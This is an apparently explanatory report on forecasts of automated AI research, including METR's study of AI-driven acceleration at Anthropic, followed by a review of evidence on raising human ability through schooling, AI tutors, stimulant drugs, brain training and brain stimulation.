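The dates forecast in December 2025 were later mostly because the model now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding, and less because of new evidence about AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates moved earlier again because new models kept to the faster trend in time horizons and Kokotajlo lowered his requirement.

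By August the group had found an alternative to the time horizon called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The forecast assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028. The starting value is hard to establish. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because of its volunteers. Anthropic's staff estimated 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 gives the spring of 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

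Medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, while Lifland's date for the same probability was October 2070.

### METR's study of Anthropic

For 11 weeks starting in August 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers examine its internal data to find out how much AI was accelerating its work. They saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, training data and computing budgets, and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

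METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one. METR's overall judgment was more cautious, and Zvi quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

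METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions were still small, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

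Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended the redactions, saying that details of the speedup could help competitors go faster. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

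Anthropic staff estimated much larger productivity gains than METR did. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic had earlier reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day, but warned in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected even to a fourfold gain. Taken literally, a gain that size would be as useful as every employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

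However, a large personal gain is compatible with a doubled pace. If a researcher spends half their time coding and half waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times faster leaves 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time. The whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace.

The study persuaded the AI Futures forecasters more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

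The group estimated the date in several ways, most of which gave 2027. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's own chart of how much research it has automated gives late 2027. Self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November gives February 2027, and the date moves later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods use data from one company or METR's interpretation of that data. The group's median dates for automated coding moved back by several years in 2025 and forward by two in 2026, so another revision of that size, in either direction, would be unsurprising.

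### Other explanations for the speedup

A doubled pace of improvement suggests an approaching SAR only if AI assistance caused it. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's models show a similar change, but not until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit a year later.

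Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, dates the industry's acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions like these.

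METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has been roughly constant since then, the other causes must have weakened about as fast as AI assistance grew. That is possible, because one-off gains run out, but it would require a coincidence.

Model size is another possible cause of the speedup, but it probably explains only part of it. In the spring of 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. Such a jump brings forward progress that would have come later, and it cannot recur every few months. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump at Mythos and still needed a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards to fit the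 data.

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

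That looks like a second acceleration at OpenAI, which the late arrival of reasoning models cannot explain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes it to a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and company president Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A straight line from GPT-3.5 to the newest models falls by about 0.05 a year, so part of the sevenfold figure reflects an unusually slow period before the break. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, presents Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan cautions that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement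 learning.

If AI assistance drives progress, the pace should rise again in 2027 as the assistants improve. If the gain was a one-off, the pace should stay level or drop back. The evidence so far fits a mixture of these explanations, and METR's 80% is at the high end of what the public data can support.

### The case for later dates

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment researcher who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote genetic enhancement, argued against confident short timelines in a 2025 dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski. He thinks today's models get most of their ability from the human thinking recorded in their training data, and copy thought far more than they originate it. When a student solves a hard problem, an examiner can infer a general ability to learn, because the student has seen few similar problems. A model has absorbed more worked examples than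 a person could read in many lifetimes, so the same answer is much weaker evidence of what it could do where no examples exist. If he is right, forecasters who extend benchmark scores are measuring how much human thought AI has absorbed, which could keep rising for years without producing a machine that can open up a new field.

Many researchers share some version of this doubt. Just over half of those in the October 2026 Cybernews poll said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

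AI's mathematical results in the fall of 2026 rule out the simplest version of Benson-Tilsen's argument. No text contained a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI's system to copy, and AI went on to solve hundreds of other important open problems. The results are still consistent with a narrower version, because people had posed those problems using concepts that people had invented, and a solution may combine known techniques through a very long search. Better evidence that AI can originate ideas would be a theory that it devised unprompted and that mathematicians then adopted for their own work. But much human research also combines known methods, and a company would replace its researchers with an AI that did this better. The argument therefore now counts more against AGI that can do everything than against a SAR in the next few years.

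Easily checked tasks may also give a misleading picture of ability because reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell success from failure, and benchmarks need the same kind of task. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's index covers such work and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR's *Notes* reports that in March 2026 METR researchers found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

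In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supported this point with data on AI's use inside OpenAI and Google. Real work there was messier than the benchmarks, and the tasks AI could complete were much shorter. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. Even so, his evidence counts strongly against reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of ordinary office work. It counts less against METR's study, which found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, because an assistant can be useful without finishing a week-long task alone.

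The new mathematical results are consistent with this objection. If it is correct, AI should progress most in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not. AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and ordinary work. A lower pretraining loss is easy to measure, but it may take months to learn whether an expensive experiment was the right one to run. The objection is strongest against early dates for LEAP's AGI, which must also do work whose quality only other people can judge.

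Research also faces physical limits. Software can write a thousand experiments overnight, but the company's chips can run only some of them, and a discovery improves the next model only once that model is trained. According to gw, outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, allowing three or four full cycles a year. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem shows little about these limits, since a proof needs no trial training runs. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, chips or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it wasn't confident in the result. Most outsiders can't weigh the evidence because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

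In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model than the AI Futures Project's, with only eight adjustable numbers. He used it to forecast that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, which is later than the AI Futures Project's date. Kwa made the forecast before METR studied Anthropic, and a speedup of the size METR reported would probably make his date earlier. Even without that change, his date is ten years before the surveyed researchers' date for HLMI, which also requires machines to do all physical work.

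## Education: how much schooling and tutoring raise ability

School is the most widely used way to make people more capable. People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but this alone doesn't show that school raises intelligence, because children who score well also tend to stay in school longer. To separate the two effects, researchers look for cases where something other than ability determined how long a person studied.

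### What an extra year of school adds

*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 studies that used three designs to estimate the effect of education on intelligence. The studies covered more than 600,000 people.

The first design follows people who took an ability test at about age 12 and another decades later. It compares people who had the same early score but then got different amounts of education.

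The second uses changes in the law. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different places, so similar boys got more or less school depending on where they lived. Each extra year of school added about 3.7 IQ points to their scores on the army's ability test at 19.

The third uses the birthday cutoff for starting school, which puts children of nearly the same age in different grades. Researchers estimate how much scores rise with age within a grade, then attribute any further jump between grades to schooling. In an Israeli study of more than 12,000 children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age.

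| Design | People | Average age at the later test | IQ points per extra year | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same early score, different education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Change in compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| School-entry cutoff | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The correction allows for journals preferring striking results.

The cutoff studies give the largest gain, but they test children while they are still in school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. Nearly half of the tests in the cutoff studies also covered reading, arithmetic or other school subjects. A year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on those tests and by 3.8 points on the rest.

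The best estimate for adults is therefore the two-point gain estimated from changes in the law, which showed no sign of fading by age 71. But this estimate applies only to pupils who would otherwise have left school at the minimum age, and no rigorous study has tested whether the gains keep adding up over many years of school.

There is less evidence of a gain for people who study longest. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) challenges the figure of 1.2 points, which it treats as the effect of a year of higher education. If two children both score 110, one on a lucky day and the other on an unlucky one, the second has more ability. She is therefore more likely to go to university and to score higher at age 50, even if university adds nothing. A study that matches people on a single early score attributes some of that difference to education.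 The estimated effect shrinks once the analysis accounts for this measurement error.

### General intelligence or separate skills

Schooling might raise general intelligence (*g*), or only some of the separate skills that tests also measure. Schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic directly. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020), they may also improve memory and reasoning by teaching better strategies or by making heavier demands on these abilities than a job would.

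Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, applied the cutoff design to 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found gains in working memory and reasoning as well as in knowledge. The gains were about the same for children from richer and poorer families, and for those with higher and lower genetic scores for cognition.

That could reflect a rise in *g* or many separate improvements. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell which had happened, because almost all of their studies reported individual tests. An earlier study, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015), examined the question directly in about 1,100 Scots who took a test at 11 and a set of tests at around 70. A statistical model in which schooling raised particular scores directly fitted the data better than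 one in which schooling raised *g*, which then raised every score.

That result comes from one group of people, born in 1936, so it doesn't settle the question. If it holds more widely, an extra year of school makes people better at certain kinds of task without helping them master unfamiliar ones faster. That can still be valuable, since a chemist needs to know chemistry, but it is less than most proposals for amplifying intelligence are meant to achieve.

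### The Flynn effect and the Norwegian brothers

The rise in IQ scores that James Flynn reported among young Dutch men also occurred in many other countries during the twentieth century, and is now called the Flynn effect. In the United States, the rise continued at 0.3 points a year, or 9 points in 30 years, until at least 2014, according to research quoted in *The Flynn Effect (Rising IQ Scores Over Time) Reverses* (2019).

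The rise has slowed or reversed in several other countries. Norwegian conscripts' scores began to fall with men born after 1975. One proposed explanation was that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested such explanations by comparing brothers in military records for men born between 1962 and 1991. A change in the mix of families would lower the national average, but a man born in 1985 would still score about as well as his brother born in 1978. If conditions had changed for all children, the younger brother would tend to score lower.

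The younger brothers did score lower, and after statistical adjustments the trend within families matched the national trend, both when scores were rising and when they were falling. In a plain-language account, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg add that less able men were not having more children than others. They conclude that the environment caused both the rise and the fall, but they can't tell from their data what in the environment changed.

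The environment can evidently move a country's scores by many points within a few decades. Countries where many children still get little schooling probably have the most room for gains. Rich countries seem to have less, since Norway's scores fell even though all its children were in school. A government trying to restart the rise would not know what to change.

The pattern of changes also raises doubts about how much general intelligence (*g*) has changed. Among adults in German-speaking countries, verbal scores have risen while spatial scores have fallen, but a change in *g* should move both in the same direction.

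### From Bloom's tutors to later trials

If more years of school add little at the top, better teaching in the same years might add more. In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor did better than 98% of pupils taught in an ordinary class, a gain of 2 SD. Bloom's problem was how to get the same gain at a price schools could afford. The website Live in the Future estimates that giving every American schoolchild a hundred hours of tutoring would cost about $300 billion a year.

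Later trials have found much smaller gains. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, pooled 96 randomized studies and found an average gain of 0.37 SD, which puts the average tutored pupil ahead of about 64% of untutored pupils. Bloom's figure came from small experiments that lasted about three weeks and tested pupils on what they had just studied. His tutored pupils also had to master each unit before starting the next, so tutoring was not the only difference.

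A gain of 0.37 SD is still large for education, where the median gain across randomized trials of programs for schoolchildren is 0.10 SD. But the 0.37 SD does not convert to 5.5 IQ points, because the trials measure reading or mathematics. A pupil who has learned fractions from a tutor may be no better at the visual pattern questions on an IQ test.

### AI tutors

AI could remove most of the cost of tutoring, and it may teach about as well as a person when students work with it. In *StudentBench* (2026), students randomly assigned to AI or human tutors made equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. Three larger trials of AI tutors in ordinary classes, also reported in 2026, had mixed results.

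The best result came from a trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. Teachers in randomly chosen classrooms were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in all. Scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 SD more than in the others. This figure includes pupils in the chosen classrooms who never used the tool.

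Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that pupils there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a year. In a study of American middle schools, the research organization Accelerate equated 0.11 SD with three months of learning. By that standard, the Sierra Leone gain equals about seven months of learning. Google also makes the product, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gain lasts.

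*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Low-performing pupils used the practice website Khan Academy during daily remedial mathematics sessions, with an AI tutor set up to coach them without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 SD for pupils who took part actively all year. Khan Academy produces similar gains without an AI tutor, so the AI may have added nothing. Nearly all pupils tried the tutor, but few used it much. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool is ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way.

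Students often make little use of educational software. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. The schools had set aside time for the program, but nearly half of the children working without an adult's encouragement never opened it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

In the third trial, at the University of Maryland, students with access to an AI tutor did worse. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in the fall of 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI study assistant to their course websites. Where sections of the same course could be compared, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant, and students took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.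 Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the assistant had harmed only its users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 SD on average, which is implausible. The university's provost, a co-author, suggested to Maryland Today that offering the assistant may have signaled that AI was acceptable and led students to use other AI tools, but the trial did not test this. With only 30 instructors, differences in teaching or grading could also have produced much of the gap. The trial was also a weak test of tutoring, since only two instructors finished the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students toward an answer instead of supplying it.

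A larger trial found the opposite (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics, and the trial randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or a term later. On exams taken without AI, scores rose by 0.26 SD when the analysis compared classes and by 0.32 SD when it compared individual students. The 95% interval for the first estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be close to zero.

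Part of that gain may have come from instructors rethinking their courses with a research team's help. Li and colleagues also mention an average gain of 0.47 SD from active learning, which requires no AI and has undergraduates discuss and solve problems in class instead of only listening.

### When AI does the work

AI can also weaken learning if students let it do their practice for them. Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. During four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some pupils practiced with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All then took a test on their own.

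Pupils with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test, which was taken without AI. Giving pupils a version that offered hints prevented most of this harm. They solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but did only about as well on the test.

A smaller trial with university students had a similar result. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs got access to an AI system either early or late in the course. Early access raised homework scores by 2.6 points. The early group then scored slightly lower on a midterm taken without AI, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

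Teachers can come to rely on AI too. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, from KIRO 7, describes another Turkish trial, in which some of 193 teachers were given an AI assistant for ten weeks. Those teachers' pupils became less motivated. Their achievement did not change on average, but it fell among pupils whose teachers had weaker results before the trial.

Stanford researchers reviewed 52 studies that can support causal claims about AI's effect on learning, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained ideas or set practice problems than when it completed their work, but neither use helped consistently.

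These trials cover only weeks or months of study, so they don't measure how much skill a working scientist would lose by relying on AI for years. But they suggest that people who hope to keep pace with AGI by checking its work may struggle. Checking a proof takes much of the same skill as writing one, and people who let AI write their proofs may never acquire it.

### How many more people at the top, and how soon

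The best-supported gain for adults is about two IQ points from an extra year of school. If everyone gained two points, the share of people above 145 would rise by roughly half, from one in 740 to about one in 480. A country of 10 million adults would have about 20,700 such people instead of 13,500. Correcting for publication bias lowers the gain to 1.4 points, which would increase the share by about a third.

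In practice the increase would be far smaller, because longer compulsory schooling affects only pupils who would otherwise leave early, and few of them are near the top in ability. If they are a quarter of all pupils, with an average IQ of 90 and the usual spread, and each gains two points, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 1.5%. Most future researchers already stay in education into their twenties, and the evidence for any gain from schooling is weakest at those ages.

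Education could add researchers by finding able children who now get too little of it. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) compared people who had earned the same scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Those from low-income countries later published about a third fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries. Better opportunities for such students would produce more research without raising anyone's IQ, though some of that research might speed up AI.

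School reforms take a long time to affect research. Norwegian boys who were 14 when the reform began in 1955 turned 25 in 1966, a typical age for starting a research career. In the places that adopted the reform last, in 1972, the first boys to benefit turned 25 in 1983, 28 years after the reform began. If a country passed a similar law in 2027 and needed two years to hire teachers, the first 15-year-olds would stay on in 2029. They could vote in 2032 but would not turn 25 until 2039. If the law instead added a year of school at age 5, the first children to benefit would turn 25 in 2049.

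Better university teaching would take effect sooner, because an 18-year-old who starts a redesigned course in 2027 will be 25 in 2034. But the evidence for such courses so far is higher exam scores at the end of a term. Few of the classes in Li and colleagues' trial had repeated the course with AI.

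## Drugs, brain training and brain stimulation in adults

Drugs, brain training and brain stimulation could act on people who already work in laboratories and governments, so the lead time might be months instead of the decades a school reform needs for its pupils to grow up. Researchers have tried all three on healthy adults and found small gains in some narrow skills, but no method that reliably raises general ability.

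### Stimulants and modafinil

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. Some healthy students and workers take them hoping to think better. All three drugs affect dopamine and norepinephrine, chemicals that neurons use to signal to one another and that influence alertness and motivation. Transporter proteins normally pump these chemicals back into the neuron soon after their release. Methylphenidate blocks the transporters, so more of both chemicals stays between the cells. Dextroamphetamine does the same and makes neurons release extra dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter only weakly and changes the levels of several other signaling chemicals.

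*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo in people who were not sleep-deprived.

| Drug | Studies | Overall gain in SD (95% interval) | Skills with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating the contents of working memory, 0.28 |
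| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; holding back an automatic response, 0.27 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

A gain of 0.12 SD puts the average person on modafinil ahead of about 55% of people on a placebo. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, which pooled 19 trials, gives almost the same figure, 0.10 SD. The true effects may be smaller, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked the necessary data, and many of those had found no effect.

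The 0.12 SD gain is probably not a gain in general intelligence, because the tests cover separate skills and modafinil clearly improved only one of them. If it were, it would equal about two IQ points, as much as an extra year of school adds, for as long as the dose lasted. The people who matter most for AI research may also gain least. Both too little and too much dopamine seem to impair performance, so a drug that helps someone with a low level can push someone else past the optimum. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, cite earlier experiments in which stimulants helped weak performers most, while strong performers did not change or got worse, and sometimes believed they had improved.

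Their own study compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The scans differed in networks linked to wakefulness and reward but not in the attention networks, and much of the pattern resembled the effect of sleeping longer. Five healthy adults, scanned with and without methylphenidate, showed the same main changes. Children with ADHD or too little sleep did better at school if they took a stimulant. Other children who took one had no better grades or test scores, although they reacted about a tenth of a second faster. The children were not randomly assigned to take stimulants, so the school results are weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

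The tests that Roberts and colleagues pooled are also much simpler than research. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem, in which a person must choose the most valuable set of objects that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and the choices are one 6-kilogram object worth $66 and two 5-kilogram objects worth $50 each. The 6-kilogram object has the most value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for another. The best choice is the two 5-kilogram objects, which are worth $100 together. With a dozen objects, finding a good solution takes systematic search.

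Forty adults took a different drug or a placebo before each of four sessions, and tackled eight such problems in each session. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem than on the placebo, and moved objects in or out six more times. On the drugs they found the best answer about as often as on the placebo, roughly half the time, but their selections were worth slightly less on average. The drugs reduced the value gained per move by as much as a 1.5-point increase in difficulty would on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants' first full selections were also more random on the drugs, which suggests they searched less systematically. Those who had gained the most per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

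The trial was small and used single doses at the high end of medical practice, so it provides little evidence about the effects of taking a low dose every day. But it offers a plausible reason why users overrate these drugs. People can feel that they are working harder but can't easily tell that each step is achieving less.

A newer trial tested exam results directly. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 students studied four short texts and took an exam on them a day later. Average grades out of 10 were 6.4 for students who took only placebos, 6.6 for those who took methylphenidate before studying and 7.0 for those who took it before the exam. With only about 25 students per group, differences of that size could easily arise by chance, but the trial also can't rule out a benefit. The results for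 taking the drug just before the exam are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of more than one grade point.

The drugs do more for tired people. *Sleep deprivation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which modafinil greatly reduced the loss of working memory after 36 hours awake. It also warns that repeated doses may not prevent a decline over longer periods, and may leave people overconfident. An exhausted research team might get more done on modafinil, but mostly by recovering ability that sleep would have restored.

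### Brain training

In brain-training programs, people practice a demanding mental task in the hope of strengthening an ability that many other tasks use. In a common exercise, they see a series of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter two or three places earlier. This uses working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate a small amount of information at once.

Almost everyone who does brain training gets better at the exercise itself. Psychologists call it near transfer when people also improve on similar tasks they never practiced, such as another memory test. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that have little in common with the training, such as reasoning or language. A researcher would need far transfer, because research is very different from exercises like matching letters.

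Practice can have very narrow effects. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practiced repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, largely by remembering them as running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

Hopes for far transfer rose in 2008, when Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that working-memory training had improved reasoning. Later attempts to repeat such results often failed. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) note in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that a typical trial has only about 20 people per group. A trial that small can reliably detect only a gain of 0.8 or 0.9 SD, or at least 12 IQ points, which is hardly believable after a few weeks of exercises. Detecting a gain of 0.3 SD takes about 175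 people per group, which almost no trial had. Successes reported from small trials therefore tend to be exaggerated or due to chance.

Sala and colleagues then combined the existing meta-analyses. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tests. It had at most a small effect on reasoning, language and other distant skills, and that effect vanished when they compared trained people only with people who had done an alternative activity and corrected for unpublished failures. The result was the same for children, adults and older people, and it also held for music lessons, chess and video games. Two of the researchers, Fernand Gobet and Giovanni Sala, reached the same conclusion in *Cognitive Training* (2023).

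Some researchers still disagree. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* describes far transfer as "still hotly debated" and recommends studying how training works before giving up on it. Sala and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that any program already tested is effective, because the programs' true effects hardly differed from one another. It doesn't rule out that a quite different kind of training, which nobody has tried, could work.

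Most of the newest trials involve older people, for whom the main aim is to keep their abilities. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025) finds limited benefits in healthy aging. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* (2026), older adults who practiced several mental control skills got better at remembering errands in a simulated week. This is the best recent sign of far transfer, but remembering errands uses some of the practiced skills, so the transfer may not be very far.

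*Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) pooled trials in people with mild cognitive impairment. The average gain on tasks unlike those trained (far transfer) was 0.23 SD, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.81, and one trial with an implausibly large effect accounted for much of that gain. In the four trials that retested people at least 12 weeks after training, even the gains on untrained tasks similar to the trained ones (near transfer) had disappeared.

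### Weak currents and magnetic pulses

In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), electrodes on the scalp pass a current of one or two milliamps through the head. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it is supposed to make them slightly more likely to fire, so that practice during stimulation has more effect. The equipment is simple enough to build at home.

In an early experiment described in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) found that stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect. If such trade-offs are common, people could improve at the skill a trial measures while getting worse at another that it doesn't measure.

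It is doubtful that a single session of electrical brain stimulation improves thinking. Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter (2015) pooled results from healthy adults for every outcome that at least two research groups had measured in a comparable way, and found no significant effect in any of their 59 analyses. Critics replied that pooling studies with different electrode positions and tasks could hide real effects. There is also a physical reason for doubt, because Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues (2018) found that the scalp and skull blocked about three-quarters of the current in human cadavers.

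Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is much stronger. A coil held against the head sends out brief magnetic pulses that induce currents in the brain tissue below. One pulse over the right spot can make a thumb twitch. Doctors use repeated pulses to treat depression. Jane Wang and colleagues (2014) reported that five days of TMS improved 16 healthy adults' memory for pairs of faces and words. Joshua Hendrikse and colleagues (2020) tried a similar multi-day course, which changed the connections between brain regions but did not improve memory.

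In one of the more careful recent trials, George Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested random noise stimulation, which uses a rapidly fluctuating current. They gave 72 adults five days of mathematics training with real stimulation at the front of the brain, real stimulation farther back, or a sham version. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was getting the real current. Stimulation at the front improved learning of calculations, but only in people whose frontal and parietal regions were weakly connected beforehand, a pattern that usually goes with slower learning. This subgroup result comes from groups of about 24 people and needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, stimulation would help weaker learners catch up but do little for people already good at mathematics.

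### Why large gains are hard

The adult brain is harder to alter than a child's. During childhood the brain forms excess connections, then prunes many of them. Mesh-like structures called perineuronal nets later form around some neurons and stabilize the connections that remain. An adult brain also has much less scope to compensate for a change than a growing brain, which can adjust the rest of its development to an unusual gene.

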